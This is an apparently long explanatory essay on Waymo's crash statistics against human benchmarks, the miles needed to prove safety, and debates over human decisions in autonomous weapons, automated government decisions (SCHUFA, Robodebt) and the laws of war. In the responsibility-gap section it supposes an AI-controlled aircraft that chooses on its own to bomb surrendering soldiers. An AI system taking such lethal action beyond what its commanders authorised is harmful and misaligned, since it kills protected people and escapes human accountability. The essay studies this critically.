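Waymo takes its human crash figures from police reports and its mileage figures from official estimates, both for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

The benchmark for human drivers has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own cars' mileage, so it must use the second rate. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the first rate for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

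The police also never hear about many crashes. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes its advantage there look slightly smaller than it is. Waymo's own crashes are much harder to leave out of the data because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires driverless-car companies to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag.

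Finally, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. If a city has 1 crash per million miles in its suburbs and 4 in its centre, and residents do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, the city's average is 1.6. But the right benchmark for a taxi that does 75% of its driving in the centre is 3.25, the human crash rate on the same mix of streets. Waymo's actual benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

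This matching is incomplete because Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages.

### What other studies found

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so the data from additional miles since then have mainly ruled out the smaller reductions in that range.

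The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Some of the advantage might come from Waymo's newer cars, so Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving recent models. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

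The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed those that weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving. For each of the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, and it had 81% fewer injury crashes.

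Teoh and colleagues didn't match individual streets or correct for unreported crashes. This makes a large difference in San Francisco, where their benchmark for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 6.71. They also counted fewer Waymo crashes because they left out minor ones. They found a 76% reduction, while Waymo reports 90%. Combining the higher crash rate Waymo reports for its cars with Teoh and colleagues' lower human benchmark would be unfair to Waymo, and the periods differ, but even that gives 47% fewer injury crashes. The finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers therefore looks secure, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the method.

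In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of crashes that people would report to the police, including minor ones, was only 35% lower than the human rate. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on very few miles.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz reported in July 2026 that critics have called for more independent evaluation, because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The crash reports are public, however, and Waymo would risk federal penalties by hiding an injury. Its mileage is harder to check, and the IIHS had to rely on Waymo's figures. Waymo also chooses what its website displays, and in September 2025 it removed the comparison of all police-reported crashes, though anyone can still download the numbers. Waymo (2025) explained that California's records miss many crashes that cause only property damage. That is a sound reason to distrust the comparison, but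 the removal would be easier to accept if an outside body had made the decision.

The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so the exclusion doesn't bias it. The result applies only to ordinary streets and doesn't show that Waymo is safe on freeways. California ordered Waymo's cars off freeways in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

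The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare Waymo with the drivers it has, but a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a taxi needs a stricter benchmark. That benchmark is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. But even if bad driving explained half of the 57 expected crashes, Waymo's 3 would still be about 89% fewer than the other half. In a 2022 study of reconstructed crashes, Waymo also simulated an ideal driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard. This driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

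Some of Waymo's advantage arises because its cars are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS's sample. This can't explain most of the difference, though, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by 82% too.

A more serious problem is that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its totals combine many versions. It drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Because each total includes the previous one, the average could mask the effect of a bad update, even though the reduction in serious crashes has looked stable, at 92% after 170 million miles (Waymo, March 2026), 94% after 220 million (Waymo, June 2026) and 95% now.

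Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly that an update has made the cars less safe. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week and, at its current crash rate, has a serious crash about once every six months. If an update doubled that rate, the next serious crash might still not happen for three months. Injury crashes of any kind happen almost three times a week, so a doubling of their rate would become clear within a couple of months. An operator should therefore monitor minor crashes and near misses after each update instead of waiting for serious crashes.

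### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are rarer still. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people. If a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a company needs enough miles to make that chance only 5%:

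n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or about 3 / F.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, and the same formula requires only about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that driverless cars do no worse, so good evidence on serious injuries arrived much earlier.

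One death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Small improvements over human drivers take even more driving to prove. Kalra and Paddock found that if driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than people, a company would have to test them for about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it, or 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The human rate might also change during testing. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

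"Driving to Safety" concluded that test-driving alone couldn't prove the cars' safety before release. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now drives that far in about 16 months, but only because it released its cars first. At Waymo's pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

Waymo's total is now almost exactly 275 million miles, but its record includes a death. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the death still has to count because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo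 in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The data don't include that death, since they cover an earlier period and leave out Dallas.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, but the IIHS's figures allow a rough check. On ordinary streets in the cities the IIHS studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been in about six. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the result would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because at the human rate there would be a 6% chance of two or fewer.

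Simulations offer some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who initiated it, and 82% in the role of the other driver. These simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make, because the sample contains only human ones. The fall in serious injuries is probably better evidence, because fatal and nearly fatal crashes tend to have similar causes. It is reasonable to expect that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, but nobody has shown this directly.

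### What Tesla and other companies publish

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The IIHS sample includes ten crashes by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that human drivers would have reported to the police. Ten would be an excellent record over 10 million miles but a terrible one over 1 million.

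For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot driver assistance in use, compared with an American average of one per 702,000 miles, a roughly ninefold difference. A Tesla owner using Autopilot must keep watching the road, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. People also use Autopilot largely on freeways, where crashes are less frequent, and Tesla's cars are newer than average. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how safely a Tesla would drive with nobody at the wheel.

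Companies' safety records differed where outsiders could compare them. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had to report its mileage to California. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used that mileage to compare crash rates in San Francisco and found a higher rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that month.

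Researchers can compare the mix of crashes without knowing mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA. But a company could have an ordinary mix of crashes and still crash ten times as often as it should. Regulators should make monthly mileage reports a condition of driving without a person, as the IIHS recommends, so they can calculate each company's crash rate.

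### What remote staff do

Driverless taxis still get help from people. Waymo's remote assistants can confirm that a junction where the traffic lights are out is safe to cross, or suggest a route past an unusual road closure. The software controls the steering and brakes throughout and can reject the suggestion.

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. This depends on a fast connection, because a car at 25 mph travels more than 5 metres during a half-second delay. A remote assistant's answer can arrive ten seconds late without causing a crash if the car is waiting somewhere safe. NHTSA's crash data don't distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, and Teoh and colleagues want the agency to start doing so.

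Companies disclose little about how often their cars ask for help. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive said that its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told the US Senate in early 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. If all the cars were out at once, each could get help at most about 2% of the time on average, which is too little for the assistants to be secretly driving them.

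The safety record therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and its assistants, so an operator who cut the number of assistants couldn't rely on that record. Assistants also make mistakes. In January 2026, one wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus didn't have its warning signals on, and the car drove past the bus.

A safety driver in every car would be a much more expensive kind of help. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles took about 18 million hours. Paying safety drivers $25 an hour would have cost about $450 million. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, nearly all of them minor, so even if the drivers had prevented every one, the cost would have been about $2.5 million per crash. They would have prevented far fewer, since other people caused most of the crashes and a safety driver's attention fades when little happens.

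### How much safer than people a car must be

Regulators have to decide how much safer than human drivers driverless cars must be before release. Kalra argues for a small margin. In a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths over several decades and compared releasing cars that were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting for much safer ones. Early release saved more lives in almost every case, partly because cars improve faster when they drive more. It could save as many as half a million lives, Kalra said in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection.

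Driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers should save lives, but it is hard to confirm that a car is that much safer. Detecting even a 20% reduction in deaths takes billions of miles of driving, so a regulator who required only a 10% reduction couldn't tell a slightly safer car from a slightly more dangerous one until millions of people had ridden in it. A large advantage can be detected much sooner, which is a practical reason to require more than 10%, even if the only goal is to save as many lives as possible.

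Another argument for a larger margin is that a car could be safer on average but worse for cyclists, who gain nothing from the passenger's ride. Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists, but the IIHS counted only three police-reportable crashes between Waymo's cars and cyclists, too few to show any reduction. A further argument is that many people accept a risk more readily when they are in control. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) surveyed people in China and found that they would tolerate driverless cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers. That means 75% to 80% fewer crashes, which Waymo's record meets for injuries but hasn't been shown to meet for deaths.

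A single crash can also end a programme, as it did for Uber after Tempe and for Cruise. If the public rejects driverless cars because an early version was barely safer than human drivers, the later and much safer versions may never arrive, and the half a million lives in RAND's estimate would be lost anyway. But a regulator who demands cars ten times safer than human drivers will let many human-caused crashes happen while waiting for them.

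A workable rule would set the required margin over human drivers for each outcome according to the evidence available. Before removing the driver across a city, a company should show that the upper end of its confidence interval for the injury crash rate is below the local human benchmark, and that no group of road users is clearly worse off. It can't show the same for deaths in advance, so it should have to keep reporting its crashes and mileage as the fleet grows. Waymo's record on ordinary streets meets the standard for injuries overall. No other company has published enough data to show whether it meets the standard.

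## Asking whether a person must make the decision

Comparing a driverless car with human drivers assumes that whichever makes fewer mistakes should do the job. Some people reject that assumption for certain decisions, above all the decision to kill. As The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) notes, some of their objections would apply however well the machine performed, so no safety record can answer them.

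### The case for letting the machine decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before firing. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress tend to do. It could also record what the soldiers around it do and report any crimes they commit.

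Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

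If machines did better than human soldiers, armies might have a duty to use them. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol already requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin compares this possible duty with the case for precision-guided bombs. He finds it contradictory that Human Rights Watch opposes autonomous weapons, partly on grounds of human dignity, when it had earlier called for the use of precision-guided bombs in cities.

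The survey shows that soldiers have much room for improvement, but not that machines would do better. Arkin's group had tested its prototype only in simulation, and autonomous weapons have no public record comparable to Waymo's. Arkin is also more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. He expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, and thinks a human must always bear responsibility for their use.

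### A system that makes half as many wrongful attacks

Suppose Arkin is right that a targeting system that fires without approval would make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers. In one campaign, soldiers would make 1,000 attacks, 40 of which would wrongly hit civilians or people trying to surrender, while the system would make 20 wrongful attacks. If each wrongful attack kills one person, the system saves 20 lives, and someone who wants soldiers to decide has to justify the 20 additional deaths.

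Having the system advise and a soldier decide could avoid the conflict between accuracy and human judgement. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, points out that a machine that is better at recognising civilians could help soldiers without having the authority to fire. If the soldiers stopped half of the system's 20 wrongful attacks and added none of their own, 10 would remain.

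But a human check can also make results worse. Rushed soldiers might approve all 20 wrongful attacks and add five on people the system would have left alone. Requiring their approval would then lead to five more deaths. This case tests whether a person must decide regardless of the outcome.

Even then, halving the error rate may not justify the system. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that robots could reduce the casualties in each conflict but increase the total by making it easier to use force. If the army launched 2,500 attacks because it no longer risked its own soldiers, the system would carry out 50 wrongful attacks, compared with the soldiers' 40.

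It also matters who is hit. Suppose the system often mistakes farm tools for rifles, so wrongful attacks on farmers rise from 5 to 12 while those on everyone else fall from 35 to 8. The total still falls from 40 to 20, but the farmers would be right to object. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends autonomous weapons only if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and as little as the technology allows. It also requires that an army be able to justify its precautions to each person it puts at risk, and an army using this system couldn't justify them to the farmers.

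### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it isn't clear whom to try here. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

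1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers and commander don't control the choice, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for it.
3. The weapon can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. It is therefore wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise, that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, as the least an army owes its enemies. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Every war has accidental deaths that are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that regularly causes such deaths.

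Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for what it does later is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. He also argues that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. A commander is responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose where they land. Destroying the machine would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

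Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but can't be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller think this comparison undermines his argument. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give a dangerous job to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it.

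They would divide responsibility for a weapon as engineers and officials already do for a bridge. A regulator decides how reliable the bridge must be, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

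Sparrow could reply that this concedes his point. Suppose a commander uses a properly tested weapon within its limits and it still bombs the surrendering soldiers. On Simpson and Müller's account, there may be nobody to blame. They accept this because they think the important question is whether the army imposed the risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for every death. People already accept the same for medicines, where a company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

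Whether a person must make the decision for the system that makes 20 wrongful attacks depends on how the system chooses its targets. If it compares sensor readings with a list of targets drawn up by officers, Sparrow's argument doesn't rule it out. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like artillery, and that their commanders could answer for them. If the system forms its own aims, his argument rules it out even though it would save 20 lives. Simpson and Müller would allow a system that uses the officers' list if it met their conditions on risk. Their view of such a system is better, because the people who set a weapon's aims and limits have enough control to answer for both.

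In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose filling the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would instead distribute responsibility through the military chain of command. A general who volunteers to take responsibility has less reason to object to being blamed than a junior officer who is blamed by default. But volunteering doesn't give the general any more control, so the arrangement protects civilians only if the general can also refuse to deploy the weapon or restrict where it operates.

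### The dignity argument

Asaro and Heyns both argue that a machine wrongs the people it decides to kill, even if they are lawful targets:

1. Before killing anyone, even an enemy soldier, people owe it to them to consider whether taking their life is justified.
2. A machine can't do this, because it doesn't understand what a life is worth.
3. A machine that decides to kill therefore wrongs its victim, however accurate it is.

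In the thought experiment, this objection applies to all 1,000 attacks, not just the 20 wrongful ones. Heyns calls it "an overriding consideration" because, if the argument is right, no level of technical competence could justify the weapons. Asaro would require each use of force to be decided by an accountable person who has the time, training and information to deliberate. Quick approval wouldn't count, and Asaro says that someone who presses a button to confirm a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton.

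The obvious objection is that a soldier killed by a machine loses exactly what a soldier killed by a rifleman loses, and a rifleman who fires out of hatred hardly shows more respect. Armies also use many weapons without considering each victim, as when a gun crew shells a map reference and never sees the people there. Sparrow later argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers in a way that accepted weapons don't. In a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued that this difference is an illusion.

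Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a wrong doesn't have to leave the victim worse off. If a court convicted a guilty man on a statistical prediction, without hearing him, it would wrong him even though he would have been convicted anyway. Heyns makes a similar comparison with trials held in the defendant's absence, which legal systems try to avoid. The comparison is imperfect because enemy soldiers don't get a hearing from the people who shoot them either.

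The artillery example is harder to answer. Defenders of the argument can point out that the gun crew's commander considered whether to attack that place at that time, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to a particular valley for the next half hour, knowing who is likely to be there, has considered much the same things. Their answer therefore saves only a weaker version of the argument, in which a person must consider each attack but not each victim. The strict version would also condemn much ordinary warfare, and the people who accept that should object to the artillery too.

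The count of wrongful attacks does leave out cases in which a soldier would spare a lawful target. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Killing him would have been lawful, so it wouldn't have counted among the 40 wrongful attacks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that a targeting system could correctly identify lawful targets and still miss reasons not to attack them. If soldiers would have spared more than 20 such people in the campaign, the system would kill more people than it saved. Nobody knows how often soldiers show mercy, or how often a machine instructed to hold back could do the same.

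The dignity argument is weakest when the target isn't a person. When a ship's gun shoots down an unmanned missile, there is no decision to kill anyone, though the gun could still hit an airliner by mistake.

### Whether the arguments apply to a driverless car

A driverless taxi that fatally hits a pedestrian also kills through a decision that nobody approved, but its software is designed to avoid people, not to choose whom to kill. Heyns makes this distinction himself, noting that robots already affect life and death in surgery and rescue work, though none of them makes the decision to kill. The dignity argument therefore doesn't forbid driverless cars, even ones with a worse safety record than Waymo's. The reason to keep those less safe cars off the road is that they would kill more people.

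A self-driving car could make a decision that a person must make if its makers programmed it to choose victims, for example by steering towards an old man to avoid a child. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government said that software must not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features when a crash is unavoidable. The makers can follow this rule when they write the software, and a person in the car would have no time to apply it.

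The responsibility argument is also weaker for cars. Sparrow bases it on what armies owe to people they set out to kill. People already accept that some road deaths are nobody's fault, such as when a well-maintained tyre bursts. The company that designs, tests and releases a driverless car controls the risk much more than its passengers do, so it is the natural candidate to answer for a crash, though the law may not make it pay.

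### Decisions by public authorities

Asaro extends the demand for a human decision to courts and other state bodies. He argues that no measure of performance would justify replacing the people who decide on someone's rights, because due process includes the right to question a rule and how an official applies it. This is the problem of legitimacy that Chesterman separates from risk and morality. The argument can be put like this:

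1. A public authority may take away someone's money, liberty or legal status only for lawful reasons, which it must be able to explain and reconsider.
2. Software that decides alone can't answer for its reasons.
3. Public authorities therefore shouldn't leave such decisions to software alone.

The best objection is that officials often explain themselves badly. They may be tired or prejudiced and invent a respectable reason afterwards, whereas a simple program applies the same rule to everyone and can record exactly what that rule was. A language model could even write a clear explanation for each applicant. But someone who has been treated unlawfully also needs a person with the authority to change the result, whom a court can question and a minister can dismiss. That person can step in when someone complains, so this reply doesn't require an official to make every decision.

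For the targeting system, the argument requires an army to investigate after it attacks, but can't require it to give its enemies reasons beforehand, since soldiers don't do that either. Heyns suggests that such weapons record what they do and that people review the footage of every lethal attack.

*Article 22* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts but does not ban decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A refusal of benefits or a visa would meet the last condition. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a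 contract, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A public authority will usually need to rely on such a law.

This leaves a loophole, because an employee can sign whatever a computer's score implies. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

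The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (wording reported by the law firm Michalsons). Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

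Sparrow had raised the same difficulty for weapons. A fighter pilot may make the final choice to fire, but if a computer labels each aircraft as friend or enemy and the pilot can't check the label, the computer has made most of the decision. The SCHUFA ruling is valuable because its test is how much a person relies on the machine, rather than whether a person took part. But it sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so borderline cases remain.

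In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. A draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

Courts have been more reluctant to let software decide criminal sentences. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of how likely an offender was to reoffend, but not to let it determine whether the offender went to prison or for how long. This is sensible, because a judge has to weigh circumstances that no rule lists in advance. Working out a pension from someone's age and contributions requires much less judgement.

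### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is an example of a public authority automating a bad rule. The government compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

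Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average her $13,000 income over the whole year, giving $500 for every fortnight, including those when she correctly reported earning nothing. It would then wrongly calculate that the government had overpaid her.

Before the scheme, officials checked about 20,000 such cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated system sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

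In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Averaging alone was never a lawful basis for a debt, even when the amount was right, so the estimate in Chesterman's 2019 paper that about one in five people wrongly received a notice understated the problem.

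Having officials make each decision would have helped only if they had been free to reject the averaging and look for payslips. Officials told to apply the same formula would have sent the same unlawful notices, but more slowly. The more important failure was the choice of rule. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging.

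Later review also failed to stop the scheme. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that some of these debts had no legal basis, but the tribunal could only correct individual debts. The government didn't appeal to a higher court, whose ruling would have been binding, and it kept sending notices to other people.

### What the person has to do

People who say that "a human must decide" may therefore be asking for quite different things:

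| Requirement | What the person does | Argument that supports it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at each decision | Considers the particular case before anything happens | Dignity, in Asaro's strict version; public power, where the law calls for individual judgement | Attacks on people; criminal sentences |
| A person who sets the rules | Decides what the system may do, where and for how long, and checks that this is lawful | Responsibility; the weaker version of dignity, if the person sets the rules for each attack | Missile defence; calculating benefits |
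| A person who answers afterwards | Investigates, gives reasons, corrects the result and accepts blame | Responsibility; public power | Wrongful attacks; refused visas |

An assessor should ask for the least demanding requirement that meets the objection. If the objection is that nobody will answer for a visa refusal, it can be met by naming an official with the power to reverse the refusal. Having another official click "approve" 500 times a day would add little. An authority could also let software grant benefits on its own but send every refusal to a person, since applicants rarely need protection from a decision in their favour.

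Answering for a decision afterwards works best when the authority can undo the harm. Australia could repay the money, though it couldn't undo the years of distress, but an army can't bring back the soldiers who were trying to surrender. This is a good reason to demand more human judgement before a lethal attack than before a benefits decision, provided people have time to exercise it. The strict version of the dignity argument requires human approval even when they don't have time and requiring it would add five wrongful deaths. Those killed would be civilians, so anyone who defends the strict version should be able to justify it to civilians.

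## Keeping human judgement in the use of weapons

Letting a weapon fire without human approval is easiest to justify when its targets are missiles and civilians are far away. It is harder to justify when the weapon searches for vehicles or people in places where a mistake could kill someone the law protects.

### Weapons that already act alone

The US Navy's Phalanx gun finds incoming missiles with its own radar and can shoot at them without an order. Its effective range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. Leaving such a gun on standby can be deadly. On 17 May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had left their Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors.

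Israel's Harpy is a *loitering munition*, a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. It can circle for hours looking for radars that are switched on, so the person who launches it may not know which radar it will hit.

Many of the drones in Ukraine are less independent. A pilot picks a target through the drone's camera, and software steers the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person chose doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon. The same aircraft would be one if different software made it look for another target after losing its link.

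The main reason to let defensive guns operate independently is speed, while for drones it is jamming. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in 2025 that software guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, not results from controlled tests, but the difference is large. To hit 30 targets, an army needs about 200 drones at a 15% hit rate and 40 at 75%.

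Armies also want to use more drones than they have pilots for. Suppose each drone needs one decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes a person 30 seconds. One person could supervise at most 20 drones, with no time to rest. An army that wants one person to supervise 50 must either let the drones make some decisions or accept hurried decisions from the supervisor.

### What the law requires before an attack

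The laws of war impose three main duties on anyone who plans an attack. *Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* means doing everything feasible to check the target, reduce harm to civilians and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

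| Duty | What a commander can settle before launch | What depends on the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the weapon reliably recognises a type of warship, radar or tank | Whether a truck is carrying troops or fleeing civilians, and whether a soldier is surrendering |
| Proportionality | The size of the explosion and the usual value of the target | How many civilians are nearby, and whether destroying the target still helps |
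| Precaution | The choice of weapon, the area and the time limit | Whether something has changed that requires cancelling the attack |

The ICRC maintains that commanders must make these judgements themselves. They don't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will hit, so before switching it on they must make sure that any strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This is feasible for a weapon that recognises enemy submarines, because a submarine is always a military object and few civilian vessels resemble one. It is much harder for a weapon that attacks utility trucks used by soldiers, because civilians drive the same trucks.

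Limits on area and time make the task easier. Suppose that, on average, a civilian truck that the weapon would mistake for a target enters each square kilometre once every 100 hours. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for six minutes has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a truck. One that searches 20 square kilometres for ten hours would encounter two on average.

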